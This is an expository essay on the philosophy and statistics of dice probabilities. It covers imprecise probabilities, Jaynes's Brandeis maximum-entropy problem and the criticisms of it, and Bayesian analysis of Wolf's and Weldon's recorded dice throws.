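Some philosophers and statisticians think the choices Ellsberg described are reasonable and change the theory of belief to allow for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the main proposal, in which a set of probability measures represents a person's beliefs. One can think of the set as a committee in which each member holds one measure and updates it by conditioning when new evidence arrives.

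Suppose the guest refuses to assign probabilities to the possible positions of the weight. The guest's committee then contains six measures, one for each loading. Across them, the probability of a six ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and that of an even number from 0.3 to 0.7, while the probability of a matching pair is 0.3 under all six. The inspector's committee contains only the uniform measure. So in this theory the guest and the inspector already differ over the first throw.

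The main argument for using sets of measures is that they can show how much evidence a person has, which Keynes called the weight of the evidence. Somebody who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and somebody who knows nothing about the coin may both give heads a probability of 0.5, although only the first has evidence for it. With sets, the first person has the single value 0.5 and the second has the range from 0 to 1. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) recommends sets to analysts who must decide whether further research is worth its cost when the evidence does not justify selecting one measure as uniquely correct.

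Using a set of measures also allows a person to neither buy nor sell a bet. Take a ticket that pays one euro if the next throw is a six. A guest with the single value 1/6 should buy it at any price below 16.7 cents and sell it at any price above. A guest who trades only when the trade is favourable under all six measures would buy below 10 cents, sell above 50 cents, and do nothing in between. If people judge each bet by the measure in their set that gives it the lowest value, Ellsberg's pattern follows. The bet on red is then worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3.

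Defenders of a single measure reply that its conditional probabilities for later throws already record the difference. After one six, the inspector's probability of another is still 1/6, while the guest's rises to 0.3. Similarly, seeing a head hardly affects someone who has already seen a hundred tosses of a coin, but it changes the beliefs of someone who has seen none. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls this stability under new evidence "resiliency". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that conditional probabilities record the distinction, but objects that this gives no reason to prefer the well-tested coin when betting on a single toss.

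There is probably no such reason. The guest can first throw a fair die and bet that the loaded die will show the same number. The probability of winning is then 1/6 wherever the weight is, as it would be if both dice were fair. This works only if the guest can choose the number. If the owner chooses it, the guest has grounds for caution. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain Ellsberg's pattern in a similar way. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person who accepts it, and people may carry that suspicion over to the urn. A single measure can represent the suspicion by giving the offered colour a lower probability.

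A set of measures can also prevent learning, as it does for the guest's six-member committee. After ten sixes in a row, the member who holds that the weight favours six still gives the next six a probability of 0.5, and the member who holds that it favours one still gives it 0.1, regarding the ten sixes as an extraordinary accident. The range therefore stays at 0.1 to 0.5 however long the series lasts. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as the consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that a slightly less extreme set avoids it. If every member must give each loading a probability of at least 1 per cent, the range for a six starts at 0.104 to 0.48 and becomes 0.488 to 0.5 after five sixes in a row.

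The philosopher Adam Elga raised another problem in 2010. Suppose a person's range of probabilities for heads is 0 to 1 and somebody offers two bets in turn. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, so the person may turn down both. Yet accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that rational credences must be single numbers, but he later acknowledged that some decision rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets. According to the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, the rule his critics proposed has counterintuitive results in other decisions.

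The guest's die is a favourable case for a single measure, because the owner has listed the possible loadings and nothing distinguishes one from another. Elga also described a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asked how strongly one should believe that the next object will be toothpaste. This case has no list of possible bags and no symmetry for setting the initial weights. A person can still name a probability and update it with every object, but will find it much harder than the guest does to justify the number they started with.

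## A die of which only the average throw is known

The guest in the previous case had a list of six possible loadings. Suppose the owner now adds that the average of a very large number of throws was 4.5. If the weight favours face f, the long-run average is 2.1 + 0.4f, which ranges from 2.5 for f = 1 to 4.5 for f = 6. Only a die that favours the 6 fits, so the guest gives a six probability 0.5.

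*Brandeis Lectures* (Jaynes, 1963) poses a problem that Jaynes had taught at a summer school at Brandeis University in 1962. A die averaged 4.5 over a very large number of throws, whereas an honest die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw. A visitor who knows the average but has no list of loadings cannot identify the die's measure, because infinitely many measures have a mean of 4.5. The loaded measure is one, and another gives probability one half to 4 and one half to 5.

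### Entropy

Jaynes's answer uses entropy, a number that measures how spread out a probability measure is. The American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced this form of it in 1948 in a theory of communication. For a die,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a face with probability 0 contributes nothing. One can think of −ln p as the surprise at a result that had probability p, so entropy is the surprise a person should expect on average. The degenerate measure has entropy 0. The uniform measure has ln 6, or 1.792, the most that any measure on six outcomes can have. The loaded measure has 0.5 × 0.693 + 5 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.498.

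Jaynes's rule is to use the measure with the greatest entropy among those that fit the information. *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) introduced the rule for the physics of large numbers of particles and described the resulting measure as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". In Jaynes's view, anyone who chose a measure with less entropy would be claiming to know something more. For someone who knows only that the die has six faces, the rule gives the uniform measure, as the principle of indifference does, but it also applies when the information rules out equal probabilities.

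### The maximum entropy answer

In the visitor's measure, the six probabilities must add up to 1, and the mean, p₁ + 2p₂ + … + 6p₆, must be 4.5. The usual derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, a calculus technique, but moving small amounts of probability between faces gives the same result.

1. Take a tiny probability ε from the 4 and another ε from the 6, and give 2ε to the 5. The total stays at 1, and the mean stays at 4.5 because 5 is halfway between 4 and 6.
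2. The entropy changes by approximately ε × ln(p₄p₆ / p₅²).
3. If p₄p₆ is larger than p₅², the move increases the entropy, and if it is smaller, the opposite move does. At the maximum neither can help, so p₅² = p₄p₆, which means that p₆/p₅ = p₅/p₄.
4. The same argument applies to any three neighbouring faces. Each probability is therefore the previous one times a fixed factor x, and since they add up to 1, pₙ = xⁿ / (x + x² + … + x⁶).
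5. The mean determines x. A factor of 1 gives a mean of 3.5 and a factor of 2 gives about 5.1. By trial, x = 1.449 gives 4.5.

The six probabilities are about 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, and their entropy is 1.614. Physicists write xⁿ as e^(−λn), and here λ = −0.371. Jaynes chose the example because the probabilities of a particle's energy levels have this form when one knows its average energy.

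The loaded measure also has mean 4.5, but it fails at step 3, since 0.1 × 0.5 is larger than 0.1². If the visitor had learned that half of all throws were sixes, the rule would have divided the remaining half equally among the other five faces, which gives the loaded measure. The owner knows the probability of a six, which the average does not determine, so a visitor who follows Jaynes will sell the owner a one-euro ticket on a six for 40 cents and lose 10 cents on average.

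### Counting the possible records

Jaynes also supported the rule by counting. If the six faces occur n₁, n₂, …, n₆ times in N throws, the throws could have come in N! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!) different orders. For large N this is roughly e^(NH), where H is the entropy of the relative frequencies. Suppose 600 throws average exactly 4.5. The faces might have occurred 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 and 300 times, as expected under the loaded measure, or 33, 47, 68, 100, 143 and 209 times, close to the counts expected under the maximum entropy measure. The second set of counts can occur in about 10³⁰ times as many orders as the first.

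If every sequence of throws was equally probable beforehand, the frequencies in a long record with average 4.5 are almost certainly close to Jaynes's six numbers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts this result in his notebook page *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), but he regards maximum entropy as a short cut for calculating probabilities in special circumstances, not as a general rule for inference.

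A visitor who gives every sequence of throws the same probability believes, like the inspector, that the throws are independent and the die is fair. For this visitor, earlier throws carry no information about later ones, so every face still has probability 1/6 on the next throw, even after a record that averages 4.5. Jaynes's numbers would be right for a throw picked at random from the record, but he asked about the next throw. To learn from the record, a visitor has to treat the die's measure as unknown, as the guest did. This requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible measures before seeing the evidence.

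### A flat prior over measures

The simplest prior gives all measures equal weight. A die with three faces, numbered 1 to 3, makes it easy to compare this prior with maximum entropy. Suppose the die's long-run average is 2.5.

By the argument above, the maximum entropy probabilities are in the ratio 1 : x : x². The mean is 2.5 when x² − x − 3 = 0, so x is about 2.303 and the probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

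For the second method, the average requires p₃ = p₁ + 0.5, and because the probabilities sum to 1, p₂ = 0.5 − 2p₁. The measures that fit form a line along which p₁ runs from 0 to 0.25. Someone who started with a flat prior over all measures now weights every point on this line equally. The average of p₁ along the line is 0.125, so the probabilities for the next throw are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625.

The two results are close, but they differ more when the average is 2, the value for a fair three-sided die. The maximum entropy measure is then uniform. This average allows p₁ and p₃ to be anything from 0 to 0.5 and p₂ anything from 0 to 1, so a flat prior gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, used this case against Jaynes's rule. They imagine that a friend has thrown a die from a novelty shop many times and reports only that the average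 was 2. They find it natural to bet on the 2, since its probability could be as high as 1, while each other face's could be at most 1/2.

*On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2015) defends the uniform answer by counting the orders in which the throws can occur. In 1,000 throws with an average of 2, equal frequencies can occur in more than 10²⁴ times as many orders as frequencies of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The two sides of the debate disagree about what should get equal weight, as a series of four throws shows. Four throws can average 2 in three ways: four 2s, which can occur in 1 order; one 1, two 2s and one 3, in 12 orders; or two 1s and two 3s, in 6 orders. Giving the 19 orders equal weight makes the expected share of 2s about 0.37, and this falls towards 1/3 as the series gets longer. Giving the three sets of counts equal weight makes it 0.5.

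The second weighting is compatible with the law of large numbers, though the same paper objects that it is not, because in a long series the frequencies must settle at the die's true probabilities. A person who does not know those probabilities does not know where the frequencies will settle. A flat prior over measures makes all sets of counts equally probable for a series of any length, whereas the weighting by orders presupposes a fair die.

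Neapolitan and Jiang do not recommend the flat prior for every die. If the die came from a shop that sells reputable gambling equipment, they would begin with a belief equivalent to having seen each face 50 times, and they think maximum entropy is then reasonable. That is nearly right for an average of 2 and less so for 2.5, as the probabilities calculated from their prior show:

| | Average 2 | Average 2.5 |
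|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 |
| Flat prior (novelty shop) | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.125, 0.250, 0.625 |
| Each face as if seen 50 times (reputable shop) | 0.332, 0.336, 0.332 | 0.137, 0.226, 0.637 |

A prior that gives each measure a weight rising steeply with its entropy can reproduce Jaynes's numbers as closely as one likes, but a person would need a reason to hold that prior.

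### Error bars for the six-sided die

van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, carried out the corresponding calculation for Jaynes's original problem, following earlier work by the philosopher Jos Uffink. He also tried a third method, which keeps the maximum entropy rule but applies it to the distribution over possible measures instead of to the six faces.

| Face | Maximum entropy over faces | Flat prior | Maximum entropy over measures |
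|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.218 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.380 |

The second and third methods also give each probability a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the person still is about the die's measure. For the six it is about 0.2 with both methods, and for each of the faces from 1 to 4 it is at least about four fifths of the probability itself. Van Enk therefore thinks it is pointless to argue whether a six should get 34.7, 34.2 or 38 per cent. He agrees, however, that only the probability matters for a single bet. If a ticket that pays one euro on a six is sold for 36 cents, it is worth buying according to the third method's probability but not according to the other two.

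The standard deviation matters when a bet depends on two throws. The probability of two sixes is the square of the probability of one six plus the square of its standard deviation. With the flat prior this is 0.342² + 0.196² = 0.155, while the first term alone would give 0.117. Jaynes acknowledged that his solution was for a single throw and could not give the probability of a pair. The visitor who has only his six numbers cannot work out how much a first six should raise the probability of a second.

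Uffink had also discussed an average of 3.5, for which the maximum entropy measure is uniform. Someone who starts from the flat prior gives every face probability 1/6 before learning the average. Afterwards, they give 1 and 6 probability 0.141 each, 2 and 5 0.166 each, and 3 and 4 0.193 each. Learning that the die has the average of a fair die makes the middle faces more probable, because an average of 3.5 limits the probability of a 1 to 1/2 but allows a 3 to have up to 5/6.

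### Friedman and Shimony's paradox

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a difficulty in the maximum entropy method. A person who knows nothing about a three-sided die numbered 1 to 3 gives each face a probability of 1/3. Suppose this person thinks the die's long-run average is equally likely to be 1.5, 2 or 2.5. After learning the average, the person would use the method to give the 2 a probability of 0.268, 0.333 or 0.268 respectively. By the ordinary rules of probability, the person's present probability for a 2 should be the average of these, about 0.29, but the method gives 1/3. The two agree only if the person is already certain that the average is 2, which someone who knows nothing about the die cannot be.

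The physicist Ariel Caticha thinks that such paradoxes come from confusing different kinds of information. His *Entropic Inference* (2012) distinguishes four cases, according to whether a person knows that the mean of some quantity is relevant to the problem and whether the person knows the mean's value. In the best case the person knows both. Physicists more often know that a mean is relevant without knowing its value, as with the average energy of a gas in equilibrium. Sometimes a person knows the value but not whether it is relevant. A person who knows neither should keep the uniform measure.

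On this account, the visitor who averages over possible values of the mean treats the last case as if it were the physicist's, although nothing marks out the number of spots as the relevant quantity. If the faces were relabelled so that the 1 counted as 2, the 2 as 3 and the 3 as 1, the same procedure would make the 1 improbable instead of the 2. Caticha says the lower probability for the 2 would be correct if the visitor knew that the mean number of spots was the quantity that mattered for this die. It would then express the knowledge that the die is biased against the 2 by an unknown amount.

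The reply resolves the paradox for a visitor who never expects to hear the average. It works less well if the owner has promised to announce the average tomorrow, whatever it is. Today the visitor will pay 33 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if the die lands on 2. Tomorrow the visitor will value the ticket at 33 cents if the average is exactly 2 and at less otherwise. Someone who knows this can sell the visitor the ticket today and buy it back tomorrow, with no risk of a loss and a profit unless the average is exactly 2. Skyrms, whose view van Enk reports, held that maximising entropy is a different operation from updating on evidence, so the two need not agree. That explains the mismatch, but the visitor can still lose money on the trade.

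### From an observed average to a constraint

Caticha also sides with the critics on what Uffink called the constraint rule, Jaynes's assumption that the observed average of past throws can serve as the mean of the visitor's measure for the next throw. Caticha argues that an observed average is data, while an expected value is a property of a person's probabilities. He calls Jaynes's general defence of the substitution "doubly wrong", because the substitution requires both that the quantity be relevant and that the sample be large enough to outweigh prior beliefs. After a single throw of six, the rule would set the mean at 6, which gives the degenerate measure. Shalizi considers the rule "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory".

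This objection has less force in the Brandeis problem itself. Jaynes specified a very large number of throws, and all three of van Enk's solutions have a mean of 4.5. They differ in how they choose among the measures with that mean.

### Which outcomes to count

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in the 1980s that the choice also depends on how finely one describes the result. In his example, as van Enk summarises it, one records the side faces visible after each throw as well as the top one. Maximising entropy over these fuller descriptions gives different probabilities for the top face, even though the extra detail seems irrelevant.

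The maximum entropy probabilities for a die depend on which outcomes the observer distinguishes. If an ordinary spotted die always comes to rest against the straight wall of a tray, a careful observer can distinguish two positions each of the 2, the 3 and the 6, because a quarter turn changes the direction in which their spots run. The 1, the 4 and the 5 look the same after a quarter turn, so the observer has nine possible pictures instead of six faces. With an average throw of 4.5, maximum entropy over the nine pictures gives a six a probability of 0.426, compared with 0.347 over the six faces, and makes a 3 more probable than a 4.

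Caticha's version of the method can avoid this result, because it maximises entropy relative to a starting measure q:

S = −(sum over all outcomes of p ln(p/q)).

If q assigns 1/6 to each of the three pictures that stand alone and 1/12 to each of the other six, the calculation gives Jaynes's original numbers. These weights come from the symmetry of the cube, by the argument that led the inspector to one sixth, not from the entropy formula.

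### Whether the average fixes one measure

Jaynes required equal probabilities wherever information is equal, and he could say that none of these rival answers breaks the requirement. A person who adopts a flat prior over measures has added an assumption to the average, and so has the customer of the reputable shop. Neapolitan and Jiang agree that the information differs between their two shops. The guest heard the same report of 4.5 as the visitor but clearly had more information, and arrived at a probability of 0.5 for a six.

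The visitor's information is hard to specify. Anyone who knows that the object is a die knows more than its average, including that it is a solid body that keeps its shape from throw to throw. This is a reason to treat its measure as fixed but unknown, but it does not select a prior. Jaynes's calculation sets this knowledge aside and gives a single answer, which does not cover the second throw. Adding the assumptions needed for the second throw brings back a choice between priors that the average does not settle. Whether some principle could settle it is part of the wider dispute over whether evidence ever permits only one credence.

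The physics that inspired the problem leaves much less to choose. Van Enk notes that energy is conserved, so an average energy remains relevant from one moment to the next, and that quantum mechanics determines how to count a system's states. No such law applies to the spots on a die, so the success of maximum entropy in physics lends little support to the figure of 0.347 for a six. Support for a probability assigned to a particular die would have to come from knowledge of how dice become biased, which Jaynes himself used when he applied the method to recorded throws of a real die.

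## A die with 20,000 recorded throws

Jaynes used data on a real die from the records of Rudolf Wolf (1816–1893), a Swiss astronomer who threw dice for decades. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, put Wolf's total at 280,000 results for single dice. In one experiment, Wolf threw a white die and a red die together 20,000 times. Suppose a statistician has the counts for the white die but has never seen the die.

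| Face | Throws | Difference from 3,333 | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | −87 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 3,449 | +116 | +2.2 |
| 3 | 2,897 | −436 | −8.3 |
| 4 | 2,841 | −492 | −9.3 |
| 5 | 3,635 | +302 | +5.7 |
| 6 | 3,932 | +599 | +11.4 |

A fair die should show each face about 3,333 times. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number, is √(20,000 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 53. Chance rarely produces a departure of more than three standard deviations, but the counts for four of the six faces are off by more than five. Keynes noted that the six came up 38 per cent more often than the four, and concluded only that Wolf's dice were "very ill made".

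### A fair die or an unknown bias

To measure how strongly the counts are evidence against a fair die, the statistician needs a rival hypothesis. The simplest is that the die has an unknown measure, with a flat prior over all possible measures. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds between the two hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the counts' probabilities under each hypothesis.

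For a fair die, that probability is the number of orders in which the counts can occur, multiplied by the probability of each order:

20,000! / (3,246! × 3,449! × 2,897! × 2,841! × 3,635! × 3,932!) × (1/6)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰.

Under the flat prior, all sets of counts are equally probable. For 20,000 throws of a six-sided die, there are 20,005 × 20,004 × 20,003 × 20,002 × 20,001 / 120 possible sets of counts, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁹, so Wolf's counts have probability 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰.

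Neither number means much alone, because there are so many possible sets of counts that each one is improbable. Even the most likely set for a fair die has a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The ratio of the two numbers is what matters, and it is about 6 × 10⁴⁹ in favour of the unknown bias. Someone who initially thought a fair die a million times more probable than a biased one would still end up practically certain of a bias.

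If every face had come up 3,333 or 3,334 times, the same comparison would have favoured the fair-die hypothesis by a factor of about a billion. No real die is exactly fair, so the hypothesis represents any die whose bias is too small to detect in 20,000 throws.

### From the counts to the next throw

The flat prior also yields a measure for the next throw.

1. If the die has probabilities p₁ to p₆, a particular series with counts n₁ to n₆ has probability p₁^n₁ × … × p₆^n₆. The average of this over all measures is 5! × n₁! × … × n₆! / (N + 5)!, where N is the number of throws.
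2. For the same series followed by a six, the formula is the same with n₆ + 1 in place of n₆ and N + 1 in place of N.
3. The probability of a six given the series is the second result divided by the first. Everything cancels except (n₆ + 1) / (N + 6).

For Wolf's die this is 3,933 / 20,006, or 0.197. Faces 1 to 5 get 0.162, 0.172, 0.145, 0.142 and 0.182. The statistician's standard deviation for the probability of a six is 0.003, compared with about 0.2 for someone who knew just the average throw.

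With two outcomes instead of six, the same argument gives a probability of (m + 1) / (m + n + 2) for an event that has occurred m times and failed n times. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Keynes attacked at length. He pointed out that the rule gives a probability of 1/3 to any event, however far-fetched, that has failed on its only trial. He added that one can easily imagine more than three such events that exclude one another, in which case their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

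A single throw of a die produces the contradiction. If it shows a two, the rule gives the two a probability of 2/3 and each of the other faces 1/3, which add up to 7/3. The version for six outcomes gives the two 2/7 and each of the other faces 1/7, which add up to 1. The contradiction comes from dividing the results into "six" and "not six", as it did with the principle of indifference, but this division makes little difference when the record is long. For Wolf's die, the two versions give a six probabilities of 0.19663 and 0.19659.

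### Two faults in the die

Jaynes asked what could be physically wrong with the die, and Rau retraces his analysis in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*. One likely fault is that cutting the spots removes more ivory from the six than from the one opposite, so the die is heavier on the side of the one and should tend to land with the six on top. *Dice Bias* (2021) reports Ed Pegg Jr.'s calculation that tipping such a die from the 3 to the 6 takes slightly less energy than tipping it from the 3 to the 1.

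The other likely fault comes from cutting the cube, since the last cut tends to leave one dimension slightly different from the other two. Faces 3 and 4, which are opposite each other, both came up too rarely. That would happen if the die were a little longer in that direction, because a long box seldom comes to rest on its ends.

One can state these suspicions as hypotheses and calculate the probability of Wolf's counts under each. Some hypotheses have unknown parameters to be learned from the counts, and the calculation gives equal weight to all possible values of those parameters.

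| Hypothesis | Free numbers | Probability of the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 3 and 4 share one probability, the other four faces another | 1 | 8.4 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Each pair of opposite faces has its own probability | 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 3 and 4 as above, and 1 and 6 may differ from each other | 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The same, and 2 and 5 may also differ | 3 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Any measure at all | 5 | 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |

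The hypothesis that combines a different length with a difference between 1 and 6 does best. It beats the unrestricted hypothesis by a factor of about 6,000, even though the unrestricted hypothesis allows all the same measures and more.

The reason is that a hypothesis is judged by the average of the probabilities its measures give to the counts, not by the highest. The best-fitting measure, which matches the observed frequencies exactly, gives the counts a probability of 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹. The best measure in the combined hypothesis gives them 1.9 × 10⁻¹², about twenty times less. But the unrestricted hypothesis spreads its weight over all measures, and most of them make Wolf's counts practically impossible. Its average is a billion times smaller than its highest probability, while the average of the combined hypothesis is only about 8,500 times smaller than its highest. An extra free number therefore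 helps only if it improves the best fit by a larger factor than it widens the gap between best and average. Giving each pair of opposite faces its own probability does not help, because the pairs 1–6 and 2–5 came up almost equally often.

Instead of these averages, Jaynes applied maximum entropy with two constraints: the average number of spots, 3.598, and a measure of how rarely 3 and 4 came up. Each additional spot then multiplies a face's probability by a fixed factor, apart from the correction for 3 and 4.

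An experiment now supports that form. Kinney, Boyce and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Dissipation Modulates Sensitivity to Corner Advantage in Weighted Dice*, printed cubes with weights in various corners and had a machine roll them 515,754 times. The probability of a face landing up rose roughly exponentially with the number of weighted corners at the bottom minus the number at the top. On a spotted die, each additional spot on top increases the difference in weight between the bottom and the top by the same amount, so an exponential law yields Jaynes's fixed factor.

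### The price of a poor measure

The evidence against a fair die is overwhelming, but using one sixth for every face would cost very little on each throw. The logarithmic score shows both. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a person gave to the result that occurred. Someone who gave that result probability 1 scores 0, and someone who gave it 1/6 scores −1.792. If a person's probabilities are p₁ to p₆ but they announce q₁ to q₆, they expect to lose

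p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p₆ ln(p₆/q₆)

per throw. This is never negative and is zero only if the two measures agree, so the score rewards people for stating the probabilities they actually hold.

*Why maximize entropy?* describes a game in which a player is paid according to such a score, measured against a baseline. With one sixth as the baseline, a player who uses the observed frequencies of Wolf's die gains 0.165 when a six comes up and loses 0.160 when a four does. The average gain is 0.006769 per throw, the figure Rau reports, or about 135 over the whole record. A player who uses Jaynes's measure, which allows for two faults in the die, gains on average only 0.000235 less per throw. If these were the only faults, chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 2.5 per cent of the time, which Rau takes as a sign of another tiny imperfection.

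The score of 135 is about half the value of an older test statistic, chi-squared, which is 271 for Wolf's die. Chi-squared adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, Jaynes (1989) recalled noticing by accident, while checking an old computer program, that the entropy differences multiplied by the number of throws were half of his chi-squared values.

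The player who gains 135 has the benefit of hindsight. Someone who starts with the flat prior and updates after every throw gains about 115 over one sixth, roughly 20 less, because they have to learn the measure from the throws. Their scores add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole series, so their gain over one sixth is the logarithm of the ratio 6 × 10⁴⁹. Comparing two hypotheses therefore amounts to comparing the scores of two people who predicted the throws one by one.

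On the made-up die that shows a six half the time, assigning one sixth to each face lowers the score by 0.294 per throw, over forty times as much as on Wolf's die. Applying the made-up die's loaded measure to Wolf's die lowers the score by 0.201 per throw, about thirty times as much as assigning one sixth does. Knowing that a die favours six therefore helps little if you badly overestimate by how much. The degenerate measure on six does worst, because its score drops to minus infinity at the first throw that shows another face.

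### Order and prior

The statistician used only the six counts, which is justified if the throws are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Peirce (1903), in *MS 473 474 1903 Lowell Lecture VII*, imagined somebody who spends Christmas recording ten thousand throws of an irregular toy-shop die. This person assumes that the throws are independent and that the frequencies will stay the same until the die wears down. The totals alone cannot show whether the frequencies stayed the same.

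Wolf also studied runs of the same face, and Keynes reports that there were somewhat fewer than there should have been. The bias does not explain this, because two successive throws of the white die should match with probability 0.169, slightly higher than the 0.167 for a fair die. Keynes gives no figures for the shortage, which may be chance. But he thought that where a human hand is involved, one trial may slightly influence the next and make runs fewer and shorter. If so, the statistician's probabilities for the next throw should also depend on which face came up last.

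After a record this long, the choice of prior hardly affects the probabilities for the next throw. The customer of the reputable shop, who starts as if each face had already come up 50 times, gives a six probability 0.196 instead of 0.197. After only 20 throws with four sixes, the probabilities would be 0.169 and 0.192, respectively. Rau (2010), in *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system*, describes such estimates as a compromise between an initial bias and the data, weighted by the person's confidence in the bias and by the number of trials. Most people would not conclude that a coin is unfair after five heads in a row, but a longer run would gradually persuade them.

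The prior has much more influence on the comparison of hypotheses. With the reputable-shop prior, the probability of the counts under the unrestricted hypothesis is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰, nearly as high as the 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ under the combined hypothesis. Sharpening the priors of the combined hypothesis in the same way raises that 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The counts are then still more probable under the combined hypothesis, but by a factor of about 30 instead of 6,000. In every version, they are far less probable under the hypothesis of a fair die.

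### The die and the thrower

Frequencies also depend on how an object is thrown. Jaynes demonstrated this in *Physics of "Random Experiments"* with a pickle jar's metal lid, whose centre of gravity is well to one side of its middle. He threw it about six feet into the air, let it fall on a linoleum floor, and counted the inside of the lid as heads.

| Method | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Spun so that heads stayed on top in flight | 100 | 99 |
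| Spun so that tails stayed on top in flight | 50 | 0 |
| Spun on its edge about a vertical axis | 100 | 0 |
| Turned end over end | 100 | 54 |

The lid was the same throughout, yet the frequency of heads ranged from 0 to 0.99. According to Jaynes, the same mechanics apply to dice, though the details are more complicated. The experiment with weighted cubes, in which the throws were not deliberately controlled, also suggests that an object's imbalance alone doesn't determine the frequencies. Kinney and colleagues found that the same imbalance in weighted corners had less effect on cubes with more weighted corners in total. By their fitted formula, a face with two more weighted corners below it than above is 3.3 times as probable as the opposite face if the cube has two weighted corners, but only 1.9 times if it has six. In high-speed videos, fully weighted cubes came to rest sooner than unweighted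 ones, and the experimenters suspect that the rate at which a die loses energy determines how strongly its imbalance affects the result.

The measure that assigns probability 0.197 to a six therefore applies to Wolf's die, thrown the way he threw it. Rau writes that the method of tossing ruled out any systematic preference for a face, which supports attributing the bias to the die. But someone who throws the die from a lower height or onto a softer table has less reason to rely on the third decimal place.

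The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon produced another famous record by throwing twelve dice 26,306 times. According to R Documentation's *Weldon's Dice Data*, he reported the results to Francis Galton in a letter of 2 February 1894. Karl Pearson used them in a 1900 paper on testing whether deviations could be due to chance. Fives and sixes made up 0.3377 of the 315,672 results, whereas fair dice would give 0.3333. The excess is small, but it is about five standard deviations. Assigning one sixth to each face gives a logarithmic score for "five or six" that is only about 0.00004 per die worse than using the observed frequency, or 13.5 over the whole record. With a flat prior over the probability of "five or six", a bias is about 1,500 times as credible as exact fairness, which is strong evidence but much weaker than the evidence for Wolf's die.

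In 2009 Zac Labby built a machine to repeat Weldon's experiment. It made 26,306 throws of twelve dice, the same number as Weldon. *Windows of predictability in dice motion* (Dimitriadis, Tzouka and Koutsoyiannis) reports that the results were close to those of fair dice and that successive throws showed no correlation. Weldon's excess may have come from his dice or from his way of throwing them. Labby's experiment cannot separate the two, because both the dice and the thrower were different.

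## Coins and dice whose starting conditions are partly known

A die obeys ordinary mechanics whether a hand or a machine throws it. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, its motion depends on its shape and density, its position, velocity and spin at release, and external factors such as gravity, the friction of the table and the elasticity of the die and table. Anyone who knew all this exactly could in principle calculate the result. Yet the frequencies of the results stay steady over thousands of throws, even though people never repeat a throw exactly. One way to see why is to consider someone who knows the starting conditions only to within a certain range.

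### A pointer over six sectors

A pointer spins over a disc with six equal sectors, numbered 1 to 6, starting at the edge where sector 1 begins. Its total turn, measured in sectors, determines where it stops. A turn between 0 and 1 ends in sector 1, a turn between 1 and 2 in sector 2, and a turn between 6 and 7 in sector 1 again. Suppose a person knows a range that contains the total turn and gives all values in that range equal probability.

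| Total turn lies between | Width in sectors | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2 and 14.8 | 0.6 | 3 is certain |
| 12 and 21 | 9 | 2/9 each for 1, 2 and 3; 1/9 each for 4, 5 and 6 |
| 12 and 73 | 61 | 11/61 for 1; 10/61 for each other number |

The first range lies inside a single sector. The second covers one full circle and three more sectors, so it contains the first three numbers twice. The third covers ten full circles and one extra sector, so the 1 has probability 0.180 and each other number has 0.164, close to 1/6.

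In a range w sectors wide, each number's share differs from a sixth of the range by at most 5/6 of a sector. Its probability therefore differs from 1/6 by at most 5/(6w), which is about 0.014 for 61 sectors and less than 0.001 for 1,000.

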